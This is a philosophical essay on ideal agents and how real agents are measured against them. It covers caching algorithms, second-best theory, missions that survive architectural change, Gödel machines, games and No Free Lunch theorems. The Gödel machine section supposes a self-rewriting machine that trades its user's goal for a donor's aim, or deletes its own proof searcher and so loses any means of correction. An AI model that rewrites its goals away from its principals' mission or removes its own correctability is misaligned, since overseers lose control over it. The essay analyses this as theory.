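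Carr answers all three with an example about a library. Kerry ought to return her books by six o'clock. But at twenty to six she is still an hour away, so she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true, and both rely on the same ranking of Kerry's options, but the second takes it as given that she will be late. Carr thinks that judgements about ideal and everyday rationality are related in the same way. A thinker ought never to forget her evidence, but if she has forgotten some of it, her credences ought to fit the evidence she remembers. The ideal rules apply to her even though she breaks them, just as the library's rules apply to people with overdue books.

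This explains how someone can break an ideal rule, but not why anyone should study the top of the ranking when everyone falls below it. Carr argues that only the top is free from convention. Any lower standard requires us to decide which limitations count as an excuse. We usually excuse people for having limited memories but not for being biased, although everyone has both limitations and can reduce them with some effort. She finds no natural way to separate the limitations that excuse people from those that don't.

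Convention also affects which inferences we accept. Carr imagines a mathematician who goes straight from the basic axioms of arithmetic to the theorem that every natural number is the sum of four squares. The inference can't take him from a truth to a falsehood, but most of us would call it a lucky guess. According to Carr, we approve only a small set of rules because we need to trust one another's conclusions, and a different small set might have served as well. Minds without limits could use every valid rule, so they wouldn't have to choose among them.

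If she is right, Morton and Sampson's dispute about Herb may have no deep answer, because whether to hold the pressure of his debts fixed could be a matter of convention or context.

It is less clear that removing people's limitations would leave only one ideal. One person might need to see 19 quokkas with black noses before becoming 80% confident that all quokkas have them, while another might need to see 23. Carr raises the possibility, without fully endorsing it, that each policy is the most accurate as judged by someone who follows it. A mind with unlimited memory and speed would still have to pick one. A recent reply to her, *Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals* (2026), argues that we can't tell whether a norm is robust by studying idealised thinkers alone, and that we also have to check that the results hold for other kinds of thinker.

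Even if Carr's defence succeeds, it doesn't give us a way to measure people. She denies that the second-best state is always the one nearest to the best. The mathematician's leap brings him closer to the ideal, yet everyday standards forbid it. Her argument also depends on beliefs aiming at truth, which determines what ranks highest. She expects some of what she says to extend to action, but constitutivists don't agree on what action aims at.

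### Designing agents and describing them

Similar questions come up in agent foundations, a field that looks for mathematical theories of agents, largely out of concern for the safety of artificial intelligence. In *Theory of Ideal Agents, or of Existing Agents?*, John Wentworth observes that researchers in the field have two purposes. Some want to design an agent. They need only one design with very good properties, so proving that such a design exists is enough. Others, including Wentworth, want to describe agents that already exist, such as organisms and markets. They have to find out what every system of a certain kind has in common, even if the shared properties are fairly weak.

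His example is logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that eventually produces sensible beliefs with finite resources. It was a major advance for designers, but we can learn little from it about bacteria or cats, which probably don't contain a logical inductor.

Millgram's proposal for a botany of agents is clearly about describing agents. Even if he is right that an ideal agent doesn't help to explain the social climber, a designer might still sensibly aim at the ideal. However, Wentworth's designers hope for an agent that performs well in the widest possible variety of environments and can modify itself without losing its goals. This is close to the agent that Millgram says nobody understands. Describing that hope isn't enough to answer him, though a single design that plainly had these properties would do much to answer him.

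In *Dovetail's Ideal agent*, a group that works on the structure of agents says it doesn't expect a single ideal. There could be one ideal for agents that a computer can run, another for those it can run quickly, and another for agents with a simplified picture of the world. But Dovetail also thinks it may be useful to compare real agents with one that no computer could run, such as AIXI, and it likens such an agent to pi. Pi is well defined, even though no fraction equals it and there is no greatest fraction below it, since 3.141 is closer than 3.14 and 3.1415 is closer still. In the same way, an unreachable ideal could be well defined even if there were no best agent among those we could build.

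Many researchers take the ideal agent to be one that maximises expected utility. A recent forum post, *We are confused about agency*, led to a dispute about whether this is good enough. The post rejects the slogan in its title and suggests that researchers already have most of the concepts they need. It compares agency to life, which has some general principles and many different mechanisms. One commenter replied that expected utility has so many anomalies and limitations that there must be a much better theory still undiscovered, as relativity was before Einstein. The post's author answered that expected utility works "quite well for ideal agents" and that there may never be a neat theory of bounded agents.

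Another commenter argued that the two can't be so separate, because a theory of agents with some limit $b$ on their resources should turn into the theory of unlimited agents as $b$ grows. The author accepted this as a test that a neat theory would have to pass, but pointed out that it doesn't show that such a theory exists. This seems right. A cache rule that could see the next $b$ requests would turn into MIN as $b$ increased, so it would pass the test. LRU looks only at the past, and a longer past wouldn't turn it into MIN, but it is still a good rule and MIN is still the right standard for it. Nobody in the exchange proved anything about expected utility, and the author's confidence in it assumes that an ideal agent has the orderly preferences that Millgram thinks most people lack.

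### When a step towards the ideal makes things worse

Someone who accepts that an ideal is well defined may still doubt that getting closer to it is good. In economics, this doubt goes back to Lipsey and Lancaster's 1956 theory of the second best. The kitchen example below illustrates the idea with invented numbers of good dinners per week.

| Shopping | Keeps to the plan | Gives up by Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
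| Fresh food for the whole week | 7 | 2 |
| Tins | 5 | 4 |

The ideal planner buys fresh food and keeps to her plan. A cook who always gives up on his plan by Tuesday makes four good dinners from tinned food. If he bought fresh food too, he would resemble her in one more way, but he would throw most of it away and have only two good dinners.

The theorem itself is more surprising. Daoust explains it with an example about fruit. Someone's welfare from $a$ apples, $b$ bananas and $c$ cherries is $F = ab + bc + ca$, and a constraint $G(a,b,c) = 0$ limits how much fruit she can have. At the best combination, the benefit of a little more of any fruit is in proportion to how much of the limit it uses up:

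$$\frac{F'_a}{F'_c} = \frac{G'_a}{G'_c}, \qquad \frac{F'_b}{F'_c} = \frac{G'_b}{G'_c},$$

where $F'_a$ is the rate at which welfare rises with apples, and so on. With the constraint that Daoust chooses, the best combination is about 0.58 apples, 0.67 bananas and 0.67 cherries, and her welfare is 1.218. He then supposes that something prevents her from meeting the first condition. One might expect that she should at least go on meeting the second. In fact her best remaining combination is about 0.33 apples, 0.63 bananas and 0.95 cherries, with a welfare of 1.108, and it breaks the second condition as well.

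Problems like this tend to arise when the value of one part of an ideal depends on the others, just as petrol is no use without a car. If each part contributed separately, an agent could improve one without worrying about the rest. But planning, persistence and knowledge plainly affect one another, so the objection applies to ideal agents with some force.

This is an objection to copying the ideal, though, not to measuring agents by it. The second-best combination of fruit achieves about 91% of the best possible welfare, which we can calculate only because the best combination is well defined. Likewise, the cook with his tins is three dinners short of the ideal planner, and by that measure he is closer to her than he would be with a refrigerator full of fish. Daoust stresses that "approximating an ideal" can mean getting a similar amount of value or having similar features, and that it is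 possible to do one without the other.

Staffel never claimed that people should simply imitate ideal thinkers, and in an earlier article, *Should I Pretend I'm Perfect?* (2017), she showed that people who aren't ideal don't always get the best results by forming new credences as their ideal counterparts would. The woman with two credences of 0.6 benefits from moving towards coherence because her steps reduce both the loss and the inaccuracy. Daoust reports from Staffel's book that second-best problems can arise when ideals have several sources that don't always agree. Suppose one requirement calls for a credence of 1 and another for a credence of 0.9, so that even a perfect thinker couldn't satisfy both. Staffel measures the distance from each requirement and weighs the distances. If the two requirements count equally and we square the distances, the best compromise is 0.95.

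Daoust constructs a second-best problem within Staffel's framework. In his example, constraints on which combinations of credences Anna can hold rule out the perfect one, and the best combination left to her breaks a condition that the perfect one satisfies. But "best" here means closest to what rationality requires. Anna should therefore break that condition to get as close to the ideal as she can, which is compatible with Staffel's advice. Daoust also stipulates the constraints, so his example shows that such cases are possible, but not how often people face them.

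### What does an ideal add to a comparison?

Sen's point about Everest, that we can compare two lower mountains without referring to it, suggests that the ideal may be unnecessary. Carr replies that only the top of the ranking is free from convention. That may give philosophers a good reason to study the top, but it doesn't help someone who only wants to compare two agents below it.

Sen's argument holds for caches up to a point. On the eight requests in the first example, LIFO, which discards the page that entered the cache most recently, has 6 misses and LRU has 8, so we can tell which is better without MIN. But the result depends heavily on the requests. If a program asks for pages 1 and 2 and then alternates between 3 and 4 for 200 requests, LIFO has 202 misses and LRU has 4. Comparing the two rules one sequence at a time only shows which rule does better on each sequence.

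With equal caches of three pages that start empty, LRU never has more than three times as many misses as MIN. Sleator and Tarjan show that there is no such limit for LIFO. Since no rule does better than MIN, LRU also never has more than three times as many misses as any other rule. A defender of Sen could prove this directly for LRU and LIFO, then for LRU and FIFO, and so on, but one comparison with MIN covers every possible rule, including those nobody has thought of yet.

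Comparison with an ideal has also corrected a misleading result. Sleator and Tarjan discuss rules for keeping an unsorted list in a convenient order. One rule moves an item to the front whenever someone looks it up, and another moves it forward one place. Earlier theorists had compared the two assuming that each item has a fixed probability of coming up, and found that moving one place was at least as good in the long run. In practice, moving to the front worked much better. Sleator and Tarjan instead compared the rules with an ideal one that knows every request in advance. Moving to the front takes at most twice as much work as that ideal, not counting the work of rearranging the list, but moving one place can do far worse. In a list of 100 items, if people keep alternating between the last two, those items swap places at the bottom and every search goes through the whole list.

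An ideal also helps us interpret a single agent's score, as the perfect match did for the cooks. Five of the cache's eight misses in eight requests were unavoidable, so a better rule could have prevented at most three. Knowing this, an engineer can judge whether to look for a better rule or buy a bigger cache. Everest's height tells us nothing comparable about Kilimanjaro, because mountains have no goal to fall short of.

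Sen's objection is strongest where people hope that an ideal will give them a way to compare agents that they otherwise lack. We can define MIN only because we already know what a miss is, and counting misses is enough to rank LRU and LIFO on any given sequence. The perfect credence we use to rank Anna and Bob is perfect because it matches the known probability of 0.5, and we could compare them with that number without imagining a perfect thinker. If we can't tell whether Zelig is doing better at his mission on the kibbutz than he did among people he was afraid of, we won't find out by imagining a perfect Zelig.

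## Whether a mission survives a change of architecture

Millgram's objection depends on the claims that an agent may lose its stake in a mission when its architecture changes, and that without the same stake it may no longer have the same mission. One can dispute either claim.

Suppose a woman runs a soup kitchen because it is part of a plan she made years ago, and she sticks to her plans. Over time she stops planning and starts to do more of whatever has been going well. The kitchen still serves 200 meals a day, so the meal count doesn't show that what keeps her there has changed, along with what could make her leave. Then some of the guests turn rude and the volunteers drift away. As a planner she would have stayed open, but now she closes within a month. Determination is partly a capacity to hold out against reasons for leaving, so Millgram is right to ask what stake an agent has in its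 mission, as well as how well it performs.

This doesn't prove she had two missions. A man may look after his father first out of duty and later out of affection, and most people would say he has been doing one thing all along. Applying the same measure before and after a change is enough for a single score, but a single mission also requires the later effort to continue the earlier one, so that if she stopped, she would be giving up what she had set out to do.

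### A machine that rewrites itself

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a theoretical computer that could rewrite all its software and still keep to one standard. It begins with two programs. One deals with the environment, and needn't be very good at it. The other searches for proofs about the machine itself. Its axioms describe the hardware, the original software, the costs and rewards of the machine's actions, and whatever the designer knows about the environment. They also include a utility function $u$, for instance the total reward that the machine can expect during the rest of its life. The proof searcher tries out possible new programs, and for each one it looks for a proof that

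$$u(\text{switch to the new program now}) > u(\text{keep the present program}).$$

As soon as it finds one, the machine runs the new program, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

Keeping the present program includes continuing to search, so the machine doesn't always take the first improvement it finds. Suppose a machine that cooks has 100 evenings left and gets dinner right on half of them. It finds a program that would get 80% right but is so large that the machine would have to erase its proof searcher to make room. Switching at once would give 80 good dinners. If another ten evenings of searching would lead to a program that gets 90% right, waiting would give 5 + 81 = 86, and the machine couldn't prove that it should switch. If the search would take thirty evenings, waiting would give only 15 + 63 = 78, and switching would be better.

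Schmidhuber proves that, if the axioms are consistent, every switch the machine makes is better than waiting for any alternative it might find later. The machine only has to prove which option has the higher value, without calculating either value exactly. In one of his examples, an agent has an empty fridge at eight o'clock and the shops close at half past. It should be able to prove that it ought to set off now, before working out the details of the route.

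The utility function is part of the software, so the machine can rewrite that too, but only if the new function is better according to the old one. It can't adopt a function just because it gives large rewards for nothing. The first change also has to be worthwhile when the machine counts all the later changes it leads to, so a series of small steps can't gradually lead the machine astray.

Gödel showed that any consistent formal system of the usual kind that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to ignore some changes that would help it, however much computing power it has. A real machine would also have to ignore changes whose proofs are too long to find. One can even construct environments in which it could never prove that any change was worthwhile. This doesn't worry Schmidhuber, who thinks that people can't do much without a proof either, but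 people often improve things by trying a change and seeing whether it helps. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) takes this approach with programs that modify their own code. It tests new versions on coding tasks, and the programs can't alter the process that decides which versions to develop further. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor that comes closer to Schmidhuber's idea by using a measure that covers all of a program's descendants. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), some other recent systems can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves.

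It isn't obvious whose mission such a machine carries out. In *2006* (2007), Schmidhuber calls the utility function "user-defined". If the user wants to feed people and the number of meals goes up, the user's mission has survived, however many times the machine has rewritten itself. But the machine may not have a mission of its own that survives the rewrites. Suppose a machine runs a soup kitchen, and a donor offers it a million meals if it permanently adopts the aim of advertising his company. If the machine could prove that accepting would feed more people, it would accept. This would be its greatest success by its original utility function, but its aim from then on would be to advertise the company.

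Similarly, Schmidhuber says that if the highest reward comes from repeating one simple action forever, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. Unlike Millgram's heroin addict, this machine perfectly meets the standard it started with. But if its axioms about the environment turned out to be wrong, it would have no way left to correct its behavior.

The Gödel machine keeps one score, but it keeps one mission of its own only while it retains the utility function and some means of applying it. Both are features of its architecture, which fits Millgram's view that a stake depends on architecture. Still, Schmidhuber gives a general and exact condition for keeping to a mission through arbitrary changes, which Millgram thought we lacked. The condition covers any mission that someone can write down as a function beforehand.

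### Agents whom someone has sent

Millgram points out that before "agent" came to mean a person in general, it meant someone you sent to do things on your behalf, as in "secret agent". He chose the word "mission" with this in mind. If a mission belongs to whoever gave it, the agent's motives can change while the mission stays the same. A spy may start working because she fears her employers and continue because she enjoys danger. Her employers can tell whether she is still on her mission by comparing her reports with her orders.

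This gives us more than a score, because somebody has the right to say what the mission is. For Millgram's politician, it is the voters who elected him. He keeps revising his idea of what serving them means, so nobody could have written down the right measure on the day of his election, but the voters can tell him when he has strayed from the mission.

The spy, however, also has to continue her mission when nobody is checking. If she comes to share the ideals of the people she is spying on, she will stop following her orders even though they haven't changed. Her employers' stake in the mission can keep her working for them only if it gives her a motive of her own, such as loyalty or fear. Whether it does depends on what kind of agent she is, since threats won't work on a spy who has lost her fear.

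Senders can change too. Suppose a ministry sends a man abroad to buy grain, and a revolution replaces the ministry with a committee that wants guns. Whether he still has the same mission depends on whether the committee is the same sender as the ministry, and that is as hard to decide as Millgram's original question. Nobody sent the woman to open her soup kitchen. We could say that she sent herself, but then the sender changes architecture at the same moment as the agent. A mission can therefore survive the agent's changes when the sender is someone else who stays much the same, but this doesn't show that missions people give themselves can survive.

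### Changing one reason at a time

Wittgenstein observed that a thread can be strong even though no single fibre runs its whole length. Perhaps a stake can last in the same way. The table below describes a hypothetical, slower change at the soup kitchen.

| Year | What keeps her going |
|---|---|
| 1 | Her plan, a promise to her parish |
| 2 | The promise, friendships with guests |
| 3 | The friendships, pleasure in a good evening |
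| 4 | The pleasure, praise in the newspapers |
| 5 | The praise, invitations to grand dinners |

If $S_t$ is the set of reasons she has in year $t$, then

$$S_t \cap S_{t+1} \neq \varnothing \;\text{ for every } t, \qquad \text{but} \qquad S_1 \cap S_3 = \varnothing.$$

Each year she keeps a reason from the year before, but by year 3 she has none of her reasons from year 1. Sharing a reason therefore can't be what makes two stakes the same. If it were, her stake in year 1 would be the same as in year 2, and her stake in year 2 the same as in year 3. Her stakes in years 1 and 3 would then have to be the same too, even though they share no reason. The obvious fix is to count two stakes as the same if they are linked by a chain of stakes, each sharing a reason with the next. This would explain how she could go from planning to following feedback without ever lacking a reason to open the doors.

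But a chain of overlaps can lead anywhere. By year 5 she would close the kitchen if she found a better way of getting invited to dinners. Few people would say she was still pursuing her original mission, even if she was serving more meals than ever. Chains can also divide. Her friendships might lead her to spend her days helping guests fight evictions, while her pleasure in a good evening led her to open a restaurant. Both projects would have grown out of the soup kitchen, but they would compete for her time, and she could hardly treat them as a single mission.

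A stricter condition is that a person must make each change for the sake of the mission as they understand it at the time. Millgram's politician seems to meet it, because he gives up goals to keep serving his voters. But the woman might meet it too, if she courted the newspapers to attract donations and went to the dinners to meet donors. The Gödel machine avoids this kind of drift because it has to prove, before the first change, that everything the change leads to will be worthwhile, but people can seldom see that far ahead.

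Overlap also takes time. In year 2 the woman keeps a promise and enjoys her guests' company, so for a while she has both an old reason and a new one. The professor in Germany in the 1930s had no such period, because he had to drop his policies while each of them still gave him a reason to stay. When people change gradually and for the mission's sake, it seems reasonable to say that they have one mission throughout. This probably covers many of the cases that Millgram agrees people manage, but not an agent that must become something quite different overnight.

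### Players and their games

People who play games can change their goals within minutes. A woman who sits down to a board game with her husband may soon be trying to ruin him, and lose all interest in doing so when the game ends. In *Games Unlike Life* (2023), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this striving play if she tries to win for the sake of the struggle and not for the sake of winning. Her goal in the game might be to collect gold tokens, while her larger purpose is to have fun. The larger purpose belongs to her lasting self, which takes on the player's form of agency only during the game. Nguyen argued in an earlier article that games make up a library of agency, from which people can borrow unfamiliar ways of deciding and acting.

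Millgram, in *Coverage Shortfalls at the Library of Agency*, likes this idea but doubts that the library is representative. Games have to be playable, so they tend to leave out parts of agency that would make them frustrating, such as renegotiating the rules. Analytic philosophers, for example, first rejected the coherence arguments of the British Idealists and later took them up again under other names.

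Millgram also thinks that a game limits what can count as a reason against a move. A chess player should worry that moving her rook will endanger her queen, but not that castles are ugly relics of feudalism. Outside games, a reason against a decision can come from almost anywhere. He wrote the article in quarantine during the coronavirus epidemic, on a trip he had taken for good reasons. When a surprise like this makes someone notice that something matters, she may rethink her ultimate goals as well as her means.

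Nguyen replies that each game has these limits but that people choose which games to play. Climbers may attempt the same route to refine their footwork, to show off to their friends or to complete a scorecard. A climber who came to practise her footwork may find that she enjoys moving gracefully, and climb for that instead. Players can also step back after a game, ask whether it was worth the effort and try another. Nguyen compares this with Millgram's own theory in *Practical Induction*, that people discover what is worth valuing by living with a value for a while and seeing how it goes. He says he has tried valuing money, novel-writing, restaurant reviewing and fly-fishing, among other things, and that each drew him into a different way of life. Playing many games is a quicker and simpler version of the same process.

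This is a good answer to Millgram's doubts about what people can learn from games. It is less helpful for missions, because the larger purpose can change too. A climber might start climbing a route to improve her footwork and later climb it for the grace of the movement. We can still count her falls as before, even though her purpose has changed.

Nguyen explains how the larger purpose, when it lasts, can guide someone who isn't thinking about it. A player absorbed in a game looks up from time to time, and if nobody is having fun she can change her approach or stop. Her wish to win gives her no reason to act outside the game. If she plays for the struggle, she won't secretly read a strategy guide beforehand, or tire her opponent out by asking him to explain Hegel's ontology, although either might help her win. Having fun together matters to her before the game, justifies her ruthlessness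 during it and still matters afterwards. So one stake, and therefore one mission, survives a change in how she decides. The change could even be one of architecture, since Millgram thinks games can be built around feedback instead of goals.

But a player can discard her ruthlessness when the game ends, and many real commitments can't be discarded like that. If Zelig really shared the kibbutz's ideal, he couldn't drop his enthusiasm for it just because it no longer helped him to fit in.

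In *Agency, Stability, and Permeability in "Games"*, Elisabeth Camp (2023) doubts that a stable self has to lie behind these changes. She suggests that people are more like chameleons, moving between ways of interpreting and acting as their circumstances change, and that the stability may lie mainly in the game. She also thinks that life and games affect each other more than Nguyen allowed. She hates Monopoly partly because playing it shows that she can enjoy other people's ruin. Even someone who plays only to please a child might become quicker to notice chances to exploit people who are short of money.

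Nguyen largely accepts her picture of the self, but he adds that each of its lasting parts must be open to judgment from the standpoint of the others. He can ask as a parent whether his philosophy is worthwhile, and as a philosopher whether he is bringing up his children well. Something has gone wrong if a man ruthlessly takes people's homes at work and thinks of himself as kind and charitable at church. But a player doesn't have to reconcile collecting red tokens in one game with avoiding them in another. Nguyen takes this idea of unity from Millgram, who thinks considerations belong to one agent if it makes sense to weigh any of them against any other.

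This is a more promising basis for one mission than an unchanging self, because it allows anything about a person to change over time. But different architectures may weigh the same reasons differently. Suppose a school fair clashes with a conference. A planner might ask which she had already arranged to attend, while a feedback-driven agent might ask which had gone better last year. Someone who switched architectures might remember all her old reasons but weigh them differently. She would still count as one agent under Nguyen's test, but she could drop her mission without noticing any conflict.

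### Who can say whether a change was worthwhile?

The philosopher Connie Rosati raised a related problem in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), which criticises the view that what is good for a person is what she would want if she were fully informed. Suppose a woman is choosing between a convent and a touring band. To be fully informed, she would have to know what each life is like for someone suited to it, such as a nun who has learned to love silence. But learning to love silence may change what she cares about and make her unable to appreciate the band as a musician would. Rosati argues that a fully informed version of a person may therefore no longer speak for that person.

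Rosati is concerned with authority and Millgram with what keeps an agent going, and one can exist without the other. A patient, for example, can accept her doctor's authority without sharing any of the doctor's motives. This partly supports Smith, who treats a person's ideal counterpart as an adviser. But the patient trusts her doctor because they agree that she should get better. If complete knowledge changed what the counterpart cared about, Smith would have to explain why the person should take its advice.

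The problem also affects Nguyen's practice of stepping back. Someone who asks whether an evening of chess was worthwhile is much the same person who sat down to play, but someone who asks this about ten years in a convent may not be the same person who entered it. If she says the years were well spent, she may have discovered something her younger self would have been glad to know, or living there may just have changed her preferences.

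The Gödel machine doesn't have this problem, because it checks every change against its present utility function before making it. A woman who followed the same rule would enter the convent only if she could first show, by her present values, that she should. She would keep to one standard all her life, but could never choose a life for the sake of something she would learn to value only by living it.

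## Whether a best agent exists

Even if an agent's goal never changes and everyone agrees how to score progress toward it, there may be no single best way to pursue it. Several ways might be equally good, which is no problem for a benchmark. There might always be a better way, just as every number below 1 has a larger one that is still below 1. No agent would then be the best, but there may still be a limit to measure agents against, as we can say how far 0.9 falls short of 1. Or two ways might be good in such different respects that nobody can rank them. Then there isn't even a limit, and calling either one the ideal is arbitrary.

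### Plans that can always be extended

Decision theorists usually advise an agent to choose the action with the highest expected utility. In *Against Optimality*, the philosopher John Pollock thinks this advice fails for an agent with many things to do, such as a rover exploring a planet. Suppose a robot with a one-ton truck has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver. Carrying both at once may break the springs, but it could still be better than carrying only the gold or only the silver. Making two trips is best, but that isn't a single action, so the robot has to compare plans.

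But plans are hard to compare too. Pollock imagines an office robot that has to deliver one copy of a document to either of two offices. Suppose delivering the copy is worth 12, minus 2 for the trip to office 1 or 4 for the trip to office 2. Recharging the battery is worth 5.

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Deliver to office 1 | 10 |
| Deliver to office 2 | 8 |
| Deliver to office 2, then recharge | 13 |
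| Deliver to office 1, then recharge | 15 |

Suppose a robot must choose between a delivery to office 1, worth 10, and a delivery to office 2, worth 8. Office 1 seems better. But delivering to office 2 and then recharging is worth 13, and adding the recharge to the plan for office 1 makes that plan worth 15. If the robot then thinks of another errand worth 4, it can add it to the plan for office 2 and reach 17. Carrying out the plans for both offices would waste a trip on a copy nobody needs. Pollock concludes that a local plan, one that covers only part of what an agent will do, almost always has a better competitor. If it were rational to adopt only the best plan, it would hardly ever be rational to adopt any.

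The example doesn't show that there is no maximum. Recharging adds 5 to either delivery, so when both plans include the same errands, office 1 always wins by 2. If there are only finitely many useful errands, the best plan is to deliver to office 1 and do all the errands that are worth combining with it. What the example does show is that a local plan's own value can't settle whether to adopt it. Pollock therefore scores a plan $P$ by what it adds to the master plan $M$, which contains everything the agent has already decided to do:

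$$\text{MEV}(P,M) = \text{EV}(M+P) - \text{EV}(M),$$

where EV is expected value and MEV is marginal expected value. Once recharging is part of the master plan, office 1 adds 10 and office 2 adds 8.

A universal plan covers an agent's whole life, so nothing can be added to it. Pollock finds it plausible that we can compare such plans by their expected values, but he rejects them because no real agent could construct one. Just 300 yes-or-no facts about the world give about $10^{90}$ situations to plan for. But people can sometimes find the best plan without listing the situations. In one of Pollock's puzzles, a player faces 300 blocks, each with an even chance of being greasy. Pushing a block's button costs $2, and the player earns $100 if a robot arm then removes the block. The arm always removes a clean block but removes a greasy one only a tenth of the time. The player has 300 turns and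 can pay a dollar between turns to look at the table. Everyone Pollock asked quickly saw that the best plan is to push each button once and never look. A first push is worth $53 on average, while a second push on a block that the arm has failed to remove is worth only $8.

If a life contains finitely many choices between finitely many options, one of the universal plans must be the best, or several must tie for best. An endless life may have no best plan. Suppose a woman who will live for ever owns a bottle of wine that is worth $n/(n+1)$ if she opens it after $n$ years. Whichever year she chooses, the next would be better, and if she never opens the bottle she gets nothing. The value approaches 1 as she waits longer, but never reaches it. If she were impatient, and each year of waiting took a tenth off the value of drinking the wine, the best plan would be to open it after three years, when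 it would be worth 0.547, compared with 0.540 a year earlier and 0.525 a year later.

Pollock has another reason to doubt that there is a best master plan. An agent's reasoning about a complicated world never finishes, so it might go on finding better plans without limit. He recommends making any change that raises the expected value of the master plan, and acting on the best plan found so far. A satisficer who has found a good enough petrol station ignores a cheaper one, whereas Pollock's robot truck would change its plan. The rule seems sensible for most errands, but it would keep the owner of the wine from ever drinking it, because every year she could improve her plan by waiting another year.

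The philosopher Paul Weirich replies that agents can still optimise if they compare only their salient options, roughly the ones they have in mind. A robot that has thought of the four plans in the table should choose the one worth 15. Any finite list has a best option, or several that tie, but which option is best depends on the list. This hardly matters to someone making a decision, who can't choose an option she hasn't thought of, but it matters more to someone judging agents. A robot that never thought of recharging would choose the best option on its list and then run out of power. To call this a failure, we would have to say which options it should have considered. Bounded optimality does this by comparing every program the machine can run, including those that would have put recharging on the list.

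### When preferences don't form a ranking

These calculations assume that the agent has a utility function, which Millgram thinks most people lack. According to a theorem that goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, someone has one if her preferences among gambles meet four conditions:

1. **Completeness.** Of any two gambles, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. **Transitivity.** If she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C.
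3. **Continuity.** If she prefers fish to soup and soup to nothing, then some gamble between fish and nothing is exactly as good to her as soup.
4. **Independence.** If she prefers fish to soup, she also prefers an even chance of fish or bread to an even chance of soup or bread. The same holds for any other odds, and for anything else in place of bread.

We can then give every outcome $o$ a number $u(o)$ such that

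$$A \succsim B \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \sum_o p_A(o)\,u(o) \ge \sum_o p_B(o)\,u(o),$$

where $A \succsim B$ means that she likes gamble $A$ at least as much as $B$, and $p_A(o)$ is the probability of $o$ in gamble $A$. Having a utility function doesn't guarantee a best option, since the owner of the wine has one. But without it, we can't even describe her as trying to maximise expected utility.

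Suppose a household wants dinners that are cheap, punctual and tasty, and prefers whichever cook does better on at least two of these counts.

| Cook | Cheapness | Punctuality | Taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Goal-driven | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Feedback-driven | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

The household prefers the planner to the goal-driven cook, the goal-driven cook to the feedback-driven one, and the feedback-driven cook to the planner. No utility function fits these preferences, because the planner's utility would have to be higher than itself. There is no best cook either, even though there are only three, because whichever one the household hires, it would prefer another. If it paid £1 each time to switch to a cook it preferred, after three switches it would be back with the first cook and £3 poorer.

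Reversing any one of the household's three preferences would remove the cycle, but each reversal puts a different cook at the top. A defender of ideal agency may reply that an ideal household would correct its preferences, but unless there is some reason to prefer one correction, the choice of the ideal is arbitrary. The household can still use a weaker ideal and look for the smallest group of cooks whose members it prefers to everyone outside the group. If a fourth cook were worse than these three on every count, the household could rule him out.

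Incomplete preferences are less troubling and probably more common. Suppose the household can't say exactly how much money a good dinner is worth, only that saving £10 is worth between half a good dinner and two. The scores below are the number of good dinners in ten evenings, minus the cost converted into dinners.

| Cook | Good dinners | Cost | Score if £10 is worth half a dinner | Score if £10 is worth two dinners |
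|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lavish | 9 | £60 | 6 | −3 |
| Thrifty | 6 | £30 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Careless | 5 | £40 | 3 | −3 |

The thrifty cook is better than the careless one at any rate of exchange, but whether he is better than the lavish one depends on the rate. The household isn't indifferent between the thrifty and lavish cooks. If it were, the thrifty cook could win the job by cutting his price to £29, but the household still couldn't rank them at that price. Neither cook is the best, in the sense of being at least as good as every other, but no cook is better than either of them. Economists call such options maximal.

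So instead of one utility function the household has a set $U$ of them, and it prefers $a$ to $b$ only if

$$u(a) > u(b) \quad\text{for every } u \in U.$$

The ideal that remains is never to choose an option when another is better according to every function in the set. Many agents can meet this ideal, and the household's preferences give no reason to choose one of them over another. The household also needs to remember its earlier choices. Otherwise, it could replace the lavish cook with the thrifty one and later rehire the lavish one at £61. Each change would be permissible, but the household would end up paying £1 more for the cook it started with.

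Smith's theory may have this structure, because he leaves the weights of helping and not interfering largely unspecified. If several sets of weights are acceptable, there could be many maximal agents and no single best one.

### Counting every environment

Even with a utility function, we have to decide how much weight to give each environment. If we count every possible environment equally, opposite strategies can do equally well. Suppose a fish market is either good or bad each day, and a cook who has seen it on Monday and Tuesday has to guess what it will be like on Wednesday. There are eight possible records of the three days. A cook who expects Wednesday to be like Tuesday is right in four of them, as is a cook who expects the opposite.

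Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, explains that all search and learning algorithms perform equally well on cases they haven't seen, if we average equally over all possible problems. The same is true of methods for choosing algorithms. Researchers often use cross-validation, which means testing several algorithms on data kept back from their training and choosing the one that does best. Wolpert considers a scientist who instead chooses the one that does worst. On this average, her predictions are as good as anyone else's. Likewise, someone who tried to match architectures to environments by their past results would do no better, on the same average, than someone who always picked the architecture with the worst record.

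With these weights every agent is a best agent, so a maximum exists but doesn't distinguish between agents. This result depends on the equal weights, which Wolpert doesn't recommend but uses as a tool for proving other things. An algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the probabilities of the problems it faces, as the cooks' averages depended on the probabilities of their three environments. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that equal weights make arbitrarily complex environments just as likely as simple ones. According to *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016), the vast majority of the weight then falls on functions that are nearly random. In such a world, the cook can learn nothing about Wednesday from Monday and Tuesday, so no method of prediction helps.

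Exact ties are also rare. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* shows that if someone picked the probabilities of the problems at random, the chance that all algorithms would tie is zero. But, as Wolpert warns, we can't choose an algorithm just by knowing that the real world doesn't weight all problems equally. The first cook does better if good days at the market tend to follow good days, while the second does better if good and bad days tend to alternate.

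Some results don't depend on averaging over problems. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) considers agents that try to learn the pattern in an endless sequence of zeros and ones. In each version of the problem, every learner fails on some sequences that another can learn. So no learner is best on every sequence, but one could still be best on average.

### An average that favours simple worlds

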